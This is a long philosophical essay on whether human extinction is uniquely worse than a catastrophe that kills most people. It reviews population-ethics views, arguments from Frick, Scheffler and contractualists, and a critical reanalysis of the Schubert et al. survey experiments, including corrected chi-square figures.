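Another argument against neutrality is less technical. Suppose a government can afford a vaccine against only one of two strains of flu, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading to humans. The first would kill 7 billion people at once and then 10 million a year for a thousand years, or 17 billion in all. The second would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected deaths are 17 million for the first strain and 8 million for the second. If the lives that extinction prevents have no value, the government seems to have more reason to guard against the strain that would kill most people than the one that would kill everyone. That seems absurd, and the simplest way to avoid this conclusion is to count the lives that would never be lived.

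A strict person-affecting view offers another response. Almost none of the 10 billion later victims would have been born without the first outbreak, since a disaster on that scale would change which people met and when they had children. If the later victims' lives are worth living despite ending early, the outbreak isn't worse for them than no outbreak. Only the 7 billion immediate deaths then count against the first strain, so the second strain is worse by a billion deaths.

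But this means ignoring 10 billion deaths because of who happened to be born, the same problem that the strict view has in Parfit's energy case. Roberts can't avoid the argument so easily either, because a person whom the flu kills at 30 suffers an ordinary loss if they could have lived longer, for example through a vaccine developed later. The argument is therefore most troubling for people who count every future death as a loss but don't count happy lives that never begin.

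### Utopian and mediocre futures

Views differ on how much the quality of the lost future matters. Suppose that the 100 billion people who have lived so far have an average wellbeing of 20, and that another trillion will live if humanity survives. Each of these later people has a wellbeing of 90 in a utopian future and 15 in a mediocre one, which is still enough for a life worth living. The table gives the value of these later lives, using a critical level of 20 and leaving aside the deaths that extinction would cause.

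| View | Utopian future | Mediocre future |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 90 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Critical-level | 70 trillion | −5 trillion |
| Average | Raises the average by about 64 | Lowers the average by about 4.5 |
| Strict person-affecting | Nothing | Nothing |
| Neutral range from 0 to 80 | Good, because the lives are above the range | Neither good nor bad |

If survivors are certain to recover, extinction is uniquely bad on the total view whichever future it prevents. On the average and critical-level views, it is uniquely bad only if the future would have been utopian. If the future would have been mediocre, both of these views rank extinction as better than either near-extinction or no catastrophe. On a strict person-affecting view, the quality of the future makes no difference to people who would never have existed, so how bad extinction is depends only on the deaths.

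The first three views all give up most of the neutrality intuition, because each makes adding a person neutral at only one level of wellbeing. That level is zero on the total view, the existing average on the average view, and the critical level on the critical-level view. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996) examines whether the average and critical-level views can accommodate the intuition.

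The total view justifies Parfit's conclusion most simply, but it also implies the repugnant conclusion. Rendall observes that both seem to follow from the idea that more good lives are better than fewer. This idea also makes the total view an odd explanation of why losing a utopia would be so terrible, because in the example above, a mediocre future with seven trillion people would be worth more than the utopia with one trillion. The philosopher Owen Clifton goes further, objecting in an abstract published by Queen's University that even a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia.

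If the neutral range has an upper limit, the loss of a utopia can matter in a way that the loss of an ordinary future doesn't. Someone who accepts such a limit can be neutral about whether a couple has a child with a fairly good life, and still think it a great loss if trillions of superb lives never begin. But Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, doubts that the limit fits the idea behind neutrality. If creating a person with a happy life does them no morally relevant good, the same should be true of creating them with an extremely happy life.

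## Would extinction be uniquely bad without a utopian future?

Someone can be neutral about creating happy people and still think the end of humanity would be a loss of another kind. Torres calls this a further-loss view. On the opposing equivalence view, only the process of going extinct can be bad, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct is better than continuing to exist.

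An equivalence view makes it very hard for extinction to be uniquely bad. Parfit's 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and going on to kill everyone adds only 80 million deaths. Torres, who accepts an equivalence view with some qualifications, points out that dying out could cause a despair that other disasters don't, because nobody could take comfort in knowing that it isn't the end of the world. That would enlarge the second difference, but to make it greater than the first, the despair would have to be more than 98 times as bad for each of the last 80 million people as dying early. After a catastrophe that killed 80%, it would have to be more than three times as bad.

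The total view, the best-known further-loss view, counts lost happiness. If the happiness of people not yet born doesn't count, some other loss has to make up the gap in deaths. If that loss happens only when humanity ends, and the survivors of near-extinction are certain to recover, then for extinction to be uniquely bad, the end of humanity would have to be worse in itself than 7.84 billion early deaths in Parfit's comparison, or 4.8 billion in the 80% version. If recovery is only 75% likely, both figures double.

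### Unfinished achievements

Parfit thought that people who care more about science, art and justice than about happiness would agree with him. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops a related idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett saw no reason to create people for the sake of their happiness, but thought it would be a shame if humanity ended soon, because some of its long projects are unfinished.

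Bennett treated this as a personal preference, but Knutzen looks for a reason that other people could share. Chimpanzees live much as they did millions of years ago, while human culture builds on itself. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one kind of stone tool to the next, but people went from discovering cells to editing genes in about 250 years. Because most of the great advances are recent, Knutzen thinks humanity has probably only begun to explore what it can do.

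Knutzen's main example is science. Justice wouldn't work as well, because it gives us reason to make institutions fair if people go on living, but no reason for people to go on living. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to continue, even though feeding the hungry is more urgent.

If the survivors recover, near-extinction only delays this work, by 100 to 3,700 years on Rodriguez's best guess. Extinction ends it, so nearly all of the loss falls within the second difference. For extinction to be uniquely bad in this way, future people would have to go on learning and creating, but they wouldn't have to be any happier than we are. Happiness alone wouldn't be enough. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. People who value only achievement should think this outcome is no better than extinction,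 however contented the survivors are.

It is harder to show that the loss would be large enough. Leaving physics unfinished would be a pity, but it is difficult to believe this would be worse than the early deaths of 4.8 billion people. Someone who thinks happiness has little value might believe it, but Knutzen doesn't go that far and suspects that lost happiness is also part of what makes extinction bad. The loss would also shrink as the work neared completion, and if humanity ever finished everything worth doing, this argument would give it no reason to continue.

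Handfield doubts that a longer history is better in itself. He quotes the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that a person can die too young but that humanity has no natural lifespan. Whether today will look like humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how long people go on. Handfield imagines two histories with the same number of lives, where each life in one is as good as its counterpart in the other. In the first, a population the size of New York's dies out fairly soon, while in the second, a population the size of Swindon's lasts far longer. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history.

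He also objects to valuing progress for its own sake, because this could mean giving up discoveries to make the period of progress last longer. Knutzen can accept both points by valuing the completed work rather than the time it takes. But then a short history that achieved just as much would be just as good, and the badness of extinction would depend on how much humanity had left to achieve.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

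The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something better could replace them. Frick similarly argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to try to sustain humanity. He thinks humanity is special because people can reason, use complex language, respond to moral reasons, and create art and science. Mogensen notes that this explains why many people want humanity to last but don't want as many people as possible to be alive at once.

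Finneron-Burns replies that people can cherish the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more sphinxes, but humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the ones that die. So Frick's view does require new people to be born, and it is unclear how many would be enough. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can stay alive and have children but can never rebuild the population. Human beings would not have died out, but this would hardly reassure anyone worried about extinction.

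If enough people survive, Frick's account can support Parfit's comparison even if the population permanently falls by 80%, though the total view then doesn't. Humanity would still exist with a smaller population, so if its survival is what matters, the whole loss comes in the step from near-extinction to extinction. But a war would also destroy languages, cities and works of art that a conservative wants to keep, and those losses would add to the difference between peace and near-extinction.

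Frick's view doesn't depend on a utopian future, but he does want humanity to flourish and not just survive. This leads to an objection by Fanciullo (2024, *Why prevent human extinction?*) to any view that values humanity's existence beyond the wellbeing of future people. He starts with a future in which every life is miserable and can't improve, which almost everyone would agree is worse than extinction. He then imagines two more futures, one in which every life is just short of worth living and one in which every life is barely worth living. Improving one life at a time would get us from one to the other.

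At each step, someone who counts only wellbeing can add up the good and the bad and compare the total with extinction. Someone who also values humanity itself has to say how much suffering that value can outweigh. If it always counts for something, it will outweigh the net suffering in some of these futures. If it counts only when enough lives are good, Fanciullo thinks the cut-off will be arbitrary.

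This is a serious problem for anyone using Frick's account to defend Parfit's claim, because the value has to be very large. In the 80% version, humanity's survival would have to be worth at least 192 billion good years. If survival had that value no matter what people's lives were like, it would also outweigh 24 years in which 8 billion people had lives as bad as today's are good, or about 39 years in Parfit's version. A sharp cut-off would avoid this, but then improving one barely bad life could add more value than saving billions of people. Both problems would disappear if the value started at zero when good and bad lives balance and grew as lives improved, but Frick's followers would still have to explain why humanity's own value should depend on wellbeing in exactly this way.

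Mogensen questions whether humanity deserves to be conserved. Cohen wanted to conserve only things that are valuable on the whole, which excludes unjust institutions even if they have some good features. People are capable of great evil and of indifference to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humanity ended. Mogensen thinks Nozick may have meant that humanity had lost the kind of value that makes the Grand Canyon or a great painting worth preserving.

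Conservatism could also count against humanity because of what people have destroyed. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions. If this continues, the losses could match those extinctions in as little as 300 years. New species may eventually take their place, as tropical rainforests arose after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but that would do little to make up for the loss to someone who values the species that exist now. Anyone who thinks species and ecosystems have value of their own must weigh their loss against the loss of humanity.

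Cohen himself doubted that conservatism was compatible with always choosing the best outcome. If he was right, Frick's account might explain why people should preserve humanity without showing that extinction would make the world worse. Mogensen disagrees, arguing that we can rank whole histories partly by how long valuable things last in them. Frick's idea can therefore support a claim about value like Parfit's, although it doesn't establish how large the loss would be.

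A related proposal is that what matters is the continued existence of rational activity. According to Queen's University, Clifton objects that we have reason to make people rational, but not to make rational people. This adapts Narveson's slogan about happiness, and Clifton argues that the objection is even stronger when applied to rationality. Frick can answer it in a way this proposal cannot, because he asks us to preserve something that already exists, not to create more of what makes it valuable.

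### What future generations do for people alive today

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks humanity's future matters partly because the lives people are already living depend on it. In one of his scenarios, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler argues that many activities would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see little reason to keep looking for a cure that would take decades to find.

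Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of Scheffler's book, quotes his conclusion that, in a specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than humanity's. He means that humanity's imminent disappearance would do more than our own deaths to undermine our ability to care about other things, though he doesn't deny that people are terrified of death.

Lenman compares this to the disappointment of people who had planned to have children and find that they can't. Handfield develops the idea with a simple model, in which the wellbeing of generation i is

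w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

Here p_i stands for the private goods that a generation both produces and enjoys, and s_i(n) for the shared goods it gets when later people continue its projects. The shared goods depend on n, the total number of generations, so a larger n can make a generation better off even if nothing about its own daily life changes.

On this account, the second difference could include a harm to everyone alive when the war begins, even those who die in its first stage, because extinction would leave nobody to carry on their projects, as later people could if humanity recovered. If this harm and the deaths are all that matter, then for extinction to be uniquely bad, the harm would have to be as bad for each of the 8 billion people as losing 24 good years of life in the 80% version, or 39 in Parfit's. A few people may care that much about their life's work, but most probably don't.

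If the harm also reaches the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, about two or three years each would be enough. But Handfield doubts that it reaches all of them equally. He thinks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, this would threaten his own projects much more than Plato's.

A deeper difficulty is that humanity will die out eventually. If the survivors of Parfit's war rebuild, some later generation will be the last and will see its projects cut short. Lenman says that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no obvious difference when this happens. Parfit compares whole histories, so the harm to the last generation could appear in all of them and cancel out.

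Handfield concludes that extinction would be very bad for the people living near the end, but that this harm doesn't give everyone throughout history the same reason to prevent it. Putting off extinction benefits the generation that would otherwise be last. The people who become the last generation instead can't complain that this made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed. So Scheffler's idea supports the second difference best on a person-affecting view, where this benefit counts and nobody is made worse off. But a generation might then protect its projects by having children whose lives would be wretched, which Handfield thinks could be worse on the whole.

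None of this requires a utopian future. Scheffler wants later people to flourish, but Knutzen points out that Scheffler emphasizes preserving the things we value, so a culture that never changed could be enough. A utopia could even be less valuable to us than an ordinary future. Handfield considers a future in which people have good lives but have destroyed our institutions and replaced them with ones we would hate. Impartially, it might be better for those people to exist, but we would have reason to wish that they wouldn't.

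Beard and Kaczmarek have also suggested that we have obligations to the dead. As Fanciullo describes their view, people in the past made great sacrifices for later generations, which will be worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living. Again, those lives need to be good but not wonderful. The argument could also make near-extinction worse, since many of the sacrifices were meant to protect people the war would kill.

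### Whom would extinction wrong?

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, so they can't reject it just because it makes the world worse, or add their objections together to outweigh someone else's larger one.

In 2017 Finneron-Burns used this theory to examine four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause suffering and death, and traumatise people who knew that humanity was ending. She accepted only the last two as reasons for a contractualist, because both affect people who exist. On this view, a utopian future would make no difference, and a painless extinction that everyone freely chose might not wrong anyone.

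*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) sets out Finneron-Burns's argument against counting people who are never born. She argues that to wrong someone is to ignore their interests, and that a person who never exists has no interests to ignore and no burden to bear. She adds that existence isn't itself an interest, because people have to exist before they can have interests.

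Beard and Kaczmarek reply with an idea found in both McMahan's work and Parfit's last paper, that if we allow humanity to die out, we fail to give possible people something that would have been good for them, even if not better for them than never existing. We can consider the outcome in which these people exist and are glad to be alive, and ask what reasons they would have to reject a principle that allowed extinction. This way, we don't have to imagine a complaint from someone who doesn't exist. On whether existence is an interest, Beard and Kaczmarek answer, with the miserable child in mind, that the kind of life a person would have matters, not existence as such.

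This is close to the dispute between McMahan and Roberts, but the contractualist has an extra worry. Almost anything we do prevents some possible people from being born. Finneron-Burns argues that if all of them could object, even ordinary activities would be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that a claim to be created can have less weight than a claim to be made better off, so counting possible people needn't make ordinary activities wrong. They admit that their arguments don't force a contractualist to change their view. They aim to show that contractualism leaves the question open, and they succeed.

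Even if they are right, Parfit's conclusion doesn't follow. He adds up the loss to an enormous number of future people, but Scanlon doesn't allow us to add up different people's claims. For Scanlon, a longer future would contain more people who could object, but no single objection would be stronger. A happier future might strengthen each person's objection, because each would miss out on a better life. But contractualism concerns what is wrong, and killing the last 80 million people could be a terrible wrong even if the second difference were small.

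### Could gains to the living make up for extinction?

In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) denies that extinction is bad in itself. He argues that nonexistence has no features that could make it bad, and that immediate extinction would be better than a million years of lives not worth living. In his view, extinction is bad because it harms the living and prevents the wellbeing that future people would have had. He thinks the lost wellbeing is bad for the world but not for the people who never exist.

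Neither of his arguments settles the matter. People accept a painful operation to avoid something worse, even though pain is bad in itself. Similarly, extinction could be bad in itself even if people would choose it over a million years of misery. And although nonexistence may have no features, a history in which humanity ends early does, and someone like Frick can say that those features make it worse.

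Da Silva then argues that large enough benefits to the present generation could make up for extinction. Suppose everyone alive could have an extraordinarily good life, but only if humanity ended with them. Their gain could be larger than the loss of the future, even if that future would have contained a very long series of good lives. Da Silva thinks this is possible whether we judge outcomes by total wellbeing, average wellbeing or excellence, provided the limit on how well a life can go is high enough.

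On the total view, the limit would have to be extremely high. To make up for losing Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, each of the 8 billion people alive would have to gain more than a million good lives' worth of wellbeing. If only 30 billion more people were going to live, a gain of about four good lives' worth for each person now alive would be enough. In Parfit's wars nobody gains anything, so nothing offsets the loss of future lives. If Da Silva is right, the size of the second difference then depends on how much wellbeing the future would contain, and extinction is uniquely bad only if that future would be long enough and good enough.

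### If flourishing successors replace us

Suppose the last humans die, but computer copies of human minds, or conscious AI systems, go on to build a wonderful civilization. This may not count as extinction, but it shows how much people can disagree about what they want to save.

| What someone wants to protect | What is lost if flourishing successors replace humans |
|---|---|
| The sum of happiness | Nothing beyond the deaths, if the successors are as numerous and happy as our descendants would have been |
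| Science, art and other achievements | Little, if the successors continue the work |
| Humanity as it exists now | Almost everything, if the successors are very unlike us |
| Projects that living people have begun | Little if the successors inherit our culture, but a great deal if they don't |
| The claims of existing people | The lives of everyone who dies early |

Bostrom thinks the species *Homo sapiens* isn't what we have reason to value, and Ord would count any new moral agents that humans create as part of humanity. Finneron-Burns reports that Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction so that they could have the resources.

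Finneron-Burns rejects this and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She uses a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why the bodies matter. From the point of view of the cosmos, it may make no difference whether humans or robots write the music, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with other humans. She concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction.

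Kinship explains why people might grieve for humanity even if its successors were happy. But it is much harder to see how kinship could make a universe full of flourishing minds no better than an empty one. If the loss of humanity matters only from our point of view, it may give us a reason to resist being replaced without making the outcome worse in Parfit's impartial sense.

The kind of successor also matters. Computer copies that kept our memories and much of our psychology might preserve much of what a conservative cares about, while an unfamiliar AI might preserve none of it. On Scheffler's account, what matters is whether our successors inherit our culture. Handfield says that if unrelated aliens happened to achieve everything we had hoped our descendants would, this would add nothing to our own lives. We need some continuity between our work and that of our successors, but they don't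 have to belong to our species.

Another possibility Mogensen describes is to care most about the values that will govern the future. Our present values are probably mistaken in many ways, but they may be a better starting point than the indifference of nature or the values of whatever species comes next. On this view, it wouldn't matter how different our descendants became from us, as long as they changed for good reasons. An AI that people had freely chosen as their successor might meet this condition, but one that killed everyone would not, even if it then flourished.

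These differences can change whether a human future ranks above a utopian one. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is could prefer that humans nearly die out and then live ordinary lives for a long time, rather than be peacefully replaced by machines with far better lives. On the total view, the machines' future would be better if there were at least as many machines as humans and their future lasted at least as long.

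## Do lay people find extinction uniquely bad, and does a utopian future change their answer?

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him, and he was right. When lay people compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone, most judge the difference between the first two to be greater, so they don't find extinction uniquely bad. When they read that the survivors would recover and humanity would go on to live in a utopia, most judge the difference between the last two to be greater. Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in Britain, in the United States and among students at Oxford. It is less clear which part of the utopian description changed people's answers.

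### How the experiment worked

Each participant ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then saw the outcomes again and had to say which difference in badness was greater. Anyone who gave a different ranking skipped this question.

The question would have made little sense to the people who skipped it. For example, someone who thinks it worse for a fifth of humanity to struggle on in the ruins than for everyone to die can't say how much worse extinction is than near-extinction. The question doesn't mention that the two differences could be equal, and it tests agreement with Parfit only in the weak sense.

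The British sample had 1,251 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, and the American sample had 855. Neither sample was representative of its country. Only 35% of the British participants were women, for instance, and their average age was 37. The researchers registered both studies in advance and randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the question. The experiment therefore compares the answers of different groups and can't show that any particular person changed their mind.

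### The five versions

Schubert explained the reasoning behind the versions in a 2018 talk, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*. A person's answer should depend on how much they care about the people who die and about the future that extinction would destroy. The control version gave only the share of people killed and left participants to weigh these two losses themselves. Two of the other versions made the deaths matter less, and two drew attention to the future.

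In the animals version, the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less for an individual zebra than for an individual human but still to care about the species. They chose zebras because losing them would hardly affect humans, unlike losing pigs or dogs.

In the sterilization version, the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. If it affects everyone, humanity ends when the last person now alive dies. This is much like Glover's infertility pill, except that the living gain nothing from it.

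The salience version used the same outcomes as the control version and added a reminder to consider their long-term consequences. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if it did not go extinct. They also read that it could recover even from a catastrophe that killed many people, but would have no future if everyone died.

The utopia version changed the outcomes themselves. With no catastrophe, humanity lives for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way". There are no wars or crimes, nobody is depressed or sad, and people are much happier than they are now. After near-extinction, humanity eventually returns to its original size and then has the same future. After extinction, no humans ever live again, and all human knowledge and culture disappear forever.

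Schubert and colleagues also gave the control and utopia versions, but not the other three, to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk.

### What people answered

The table shows how many participants judged the second difference to be greater, out of those who gave the expected ranking.

| Group | Control | Animals | Sterilization | Salience | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
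| Britain | 23% (50 of 213) | 44% (98 of 221) | 47% (97 of 208) | 50% (97 of 193) | 77% (165 of 215) |
| United States | 19% (27 of 144) | 35% (55 of 159) | 29% (44 of 153) | 39% (58 of 147) | 67% (105 of 157) |
| Oxford students | 37% (24 of 65) | – | – | – | 77% (63 of 82) |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% (24 of 28) | – | – | – | 95% (35 of 37) |

In the control version, between 63% and 81% of lay people chose the first difference, as Parfit expected. The majority might have been even larger with his own figures, in which the war kills 99%, because more of the deaths would occur in the first step and recovery would seem less plausible.

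Only the utopia version led a clear majority of lay people to find extinction uniquely bad. In Britain, the salience version split participants almost evenly, 97 to 96. The utopia version's effect was very large for a survey experiment. Compared with the control version, it multiplied the odds of choosing the second difference by about 11 in Britain and 9 in the United States.

Every version raised the share above the control group's in both countries, but for sterilization in the United States the rise was only 10 percentage points. Schubert and colleagues report this rise as not significant, because the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large was 0.059, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They used a cautious form of the test, and without its correction for small samples the probability is about 0.04, which is below the threshold. A better reading is that the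 American sample was too small to show whether the sterilization version had an effect, since the data are consistent with a true effect of anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

### Errors in the printed statistics

Some of the test results printed in the paper don't match its counts. Schubert and colleagues compared the groups with a chi-square test, which measures how far the answers differ from what we would expect if the underlying share of people giving each answer were the same in both groups. For comparisons like these, a value above about 3.84 counts as significant. The table gives the printed values for the British sample next to values recalculated from the counts, using the same correction.

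| Comparison in the British sample | Printed value | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and control | 8.82 | 20.1 |
| Sterilization and control | 23.83 | 23.8 |
| Salience and control | 29.90 | 30.3 |
| Utopia and control | 30.30 | 119.3 |
| Utopia and salience | 29.90 | 29.9 |

The errors look like copying mistakes. The value printed for animals belongs to the American sample, and the value printed for utopia belongs to the comparison between salience and control. The American and Oxford values all match their counts. The conclusions still hold, and the evidence on animals and utopia is stronger than the paper indicates.

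### People who ranked the outcomes differently

The percentages in the paper leave out everyone who didn't give the expected ranking. Schubert put this group at about 10% in the talk and advised against reading much into it, because online surveys always produce some puzzling answers. In the published studies it was often larger, ranging from 8% to 22% across the versions in the two general samples and reaching 34% among the Oxford students who saw the control version.

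Almost none of these people can consistently think extinction uniquely bad, since that requires ranking extinction worst. Counting them as disagreeing with Parfit gives the share of everyone who saw each version:

| Group | Control | Animals | Sterilization | Salience | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 19% | 40% | 38% | 39% | 67% |
| United States | 16% | 32% | 26% | 33% | 60% |
| Oxford students | 24% | – | – | – | 65% |
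| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 77% | – | – | – | 88% |

By this count, the effect of utopia remains, but some smaller patterns do not. In Britain, the share of people who find extinction uniquely bad is no longer higher in the salience version than in the animals and sterilization versions. Schubert and colleagues note that slightly more Oxford students than members of the public found extinction uniquely bad in the control version. The gap between the students and the British sample shrinks from 13 points to 5, which could easily be due to chance.

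Another reason to count everyone is that random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may no longer be alike once some people have dropped out. At Oxford, 34% of the control group dropped out but only 15% of the utopia group did, a gap too large to be due to chance. Perhaps some students in the control group thought near-extinction would be the worst outcome because the survivors would suffer so much, a worry that the promise of utopia removes.

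Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone who dropped out of the control group would have chosen the second difference, and that nobody who dropped out of the utopia group would have. The shares choosing it would then be 37% in the control group and 67% in the utopia group in Britain, and 29% and 60% in the United States, so the effect would still be large. At Oxford they would be 59% and 65%, leaving almost no effect. The assumption is far-fetched, but it shows that the finding is much more secure in the two general samples than among the students.

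### How much comes from thinking about the long term?

Schubert and colleagues interpret the utopia version as making people think about the long term and also telling them it will be extraordinarily good, while the salience version only makes them think about it. On this reading, the change in the salience group's answers is the effect of thinking about the long term at all, and the further rise in the utopia group is the effect of the future's quality.

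In Britain, the share rose by 27 points from control to salience and by another 26 from salience to utopia, so the reminder alone accounted for about half of the rise. In the United States, the two steps were 21 and 27 points, so the reminder accounted for 43%. Counting everyone who saw each version lowers the reminder's part to 42% in Britain and 37% in the United States. The groups are small, so even on the original count the reminder's part could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds in Britain, and from a quarter to three fifths in the United States.

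Later accounts have tended to describe the salience version of the experiment and leave out the utopia version. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) reports the 50% and 39% from the salience version but doesn't mention the utopia version. It uses the experiment to argue that people overlook long-term effects because nearer ones are more noticeable. But those figures mean that half of the British participants and three in five of the Americans still chose the first difference right after a reminder to consider the long term. Inattention can't explain those answers unless the participants ignored the reminder.

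Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, described the utopia version as another way of getting people to think further ahead, and claimed that people who do so tend to agree that extinction is "a far worse outcome than any other". This goes beyond the evidence. People in the utopia group received new information about what would happen, as well as a reason to think about it. They also judged only which of two differences was greater, not whether extinction was far worse.

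Schubert and colleagues caution that the answers in the control version may not be people's considered views, because they partly reflect a failure to think about the long term. Adding a few sentences did double the share who chose the second difference. But this result compares different groups, so researchers would have to ask the same people more than once to find out whether individuals would change their answers.

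### Which part of the utopia mattered?

The utopia version differs from the salience version in more than the quality of the future.

| | Control | Salience | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the future | Not mentioned | Could be long | Very long |
| Recovery after 80% die | Not mentioned | Possible | Certain, to the original population |
| Quality of the future | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Better than today in every way |
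| What extinction takes away besides lives | Not mentioned | The future | The future, with all knowledge and culture |
| Instruction to consider the long term | No | Yes | No |

In the utopia condition, humanity is certain to recover and to have a long future, whereas in the salience condition both are only possible. These changes could raise the share who choose the second difference even if the quality of the future had no effect. Someone who accepts the total view, expects future lives to be about as good as today's, and thinks the survivors have a 55% chance of recovering would find the second difference greater only if the later future would last more than 240 years at today's population. If recovery were certain, 24 years would be enough. Such a person might well switch from the first difference to the second on learning that humanity would recover, even if the future were no better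 than the present.

In the talk, Schubert said that people might doubt that the future will be good, or that humanity could recover after losing 80% of its members. The utopia version addresses both doubts at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The published paper draws a conclusion only about the quality of the future.

The sentence about knowledge and culture adds a different kind of loss. Someone who cares about humanity's achievements but is neutral about creating happy people could choose the second difference because of that sentence alone. This attitude may be common. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans why extinction would be bad, the loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly. Participants in the control group could have worked out for themselves that extinction would end human culture, but the text they read didn't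 mention it.

The wording might also have steered people. In the utopia version, the outcomes with no catastrophe and with near-extinction end with almost the same three sentences of good news, while extinction ends in permanent loss. A participant who skimmed them might have chosen the second difference, between near-extinction and extinction, because the first two descriptions look alike and the third looks very different. Some may also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Schubert called the utopia version "a very strong manipulation" and thought it unclear whether a milder version would persuade as many people.

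None of the five versions describes a long future of ordinary lives, or a long and bad one. This is the most important gap for anyone asking whether extinction seems uniquely bad because we would lose a utopia. On the total view, if recovery is certain, a long ordinary future is easily enough to make the second difference greater, whereas on the average or critical-level view such a future might not be worth having at all. All these views imply that the second difference is greater in the utopia version, so the majority's answer there doesn't show which view is closest to how lay people think.

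A better test would keep the certain recovery, the very long future and the loss of culture in every version, and change only how good life is. One group would read that people live in a utopia, another that they live about as well as today, and a third that most of them are miserable. If the share choosing the second difference stayed near 77% in the group that read about ordinary lives, the result would not depend on a utopia. If it fell back to 50%, the quality of life would explain why the share rose above that of the salience group. The version with miserable lives would show whether people think a future can be bad enough to make its loss a relief, or want humanity to survive however bad life gets.

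The results count against the idea that most lay people hold a strict person-affecting view. On that view, people who would never have existed can't lose a utopia. People already alive might live to enjoy it, but most of them die in the first step, so the promise of utopia makes the first difference larger. If most participants had reasoned this way, they would have chosen the first difference in the utopia version too. Only 23% of those who answered in Britain and 33% in the United States did. Some of these people may hold a person-affecting view, while others may think that killing billions is worse than losing any future, or may not have believed what they read.

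### Neglecting the future or doubting it

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who chose the first difference in the control version often did so because they neglected the long-term consequences. Their evidence is that a reminder of those consequences changed many answers. Schubert said the reminder added no real information, since people could have drawn the same inferences themselves.

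But someone can think carefully about the long term and still choose the first difference. On the total view, anyone who gives the survivors no better than an even chance of recovery should choose it, however long or good the future would be. The control version gave no information about recovery. A catastrophe that killed 80% of people would leave about 1.6 billion, roughly as many as were alive in 1900, which makes recovery sound likely. But a participant who imagined ruined cities and failed harvests might reasonably have doubted it. Someone who expected the future to be bleak could also have chosen the first difference.

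The salience version may have changed people's beliefs about recovery as well as directing their attention to it, because it describes recovery and a long future as possible. Someone who had assumed that civilization was finished might learn a lot from this, while someone who already put the chance of recovery at 30% would learn nothing. Neglect still seems the more likely explanation for most of the rise, since the reminder is so vague about how probable recovery is. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have asked control participants how likely they thought recovery was, then checked whether those who expected it were more likely to choose the second difference.

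### Do people choose the first difference because of the deaths?

Schubert and colleagues also conclude that people focus on the victims. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled when the victims were zebras or when people became infertile instead of dying. We would expect this if strong feelings for dying humans lead people to focus on the first difference.

Even when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, most participants (53% of the British and 71% of the Americans) judged the step to 80% worse than the step from 80% to 100%. Infertility is a serious harm too, and sympathy for people who want children may explain some of these answers. But it would be surprising if that sympathy were nearly as strong as the response to billions of deaths.

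A simpler explanation is that some people were comparing the percentages. The first difference is 80% of a population and the second is only 20%, whether the population is human or zebra and whether the harm is death or infertility. Someone who picked the larger number would choose the first difference every time, even without strong feelings about the victims. The researchers could test this by asking about a catastrophe that affects 50% of people, because the two percentages would then be equal.

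The two versions also changed more than how people felt about the victims. If 80% of people became infertile, everyone would still be alive to run the farms, hospitals and schools while the remaining 20% had children, so humanity's recovery would seem much more secure than after a catastrophe that killed billions. Universal infertility would also leave a last generation to grow old with nobody to look after it, a harm that adds to the second difference but has nothing to do with the distant future. Either change could have raised the share in Britain. The gap between the British and American results, 47% against 29%, is unlikely to be due to chance, so it would be unwise to rely much on the British figure alone.

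The zebra result could also arise because people value animals mainly as members of a species and humans mainly as individuals. They would then worry more about losing the last zebras than about losing any particular zebra. If so, weaker sympathy for each victim doesn't explain the answers, and we can't infer from them how people would judge human extinction if they felt less for those who died.

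### Do people who reflect more agree with Parfit?

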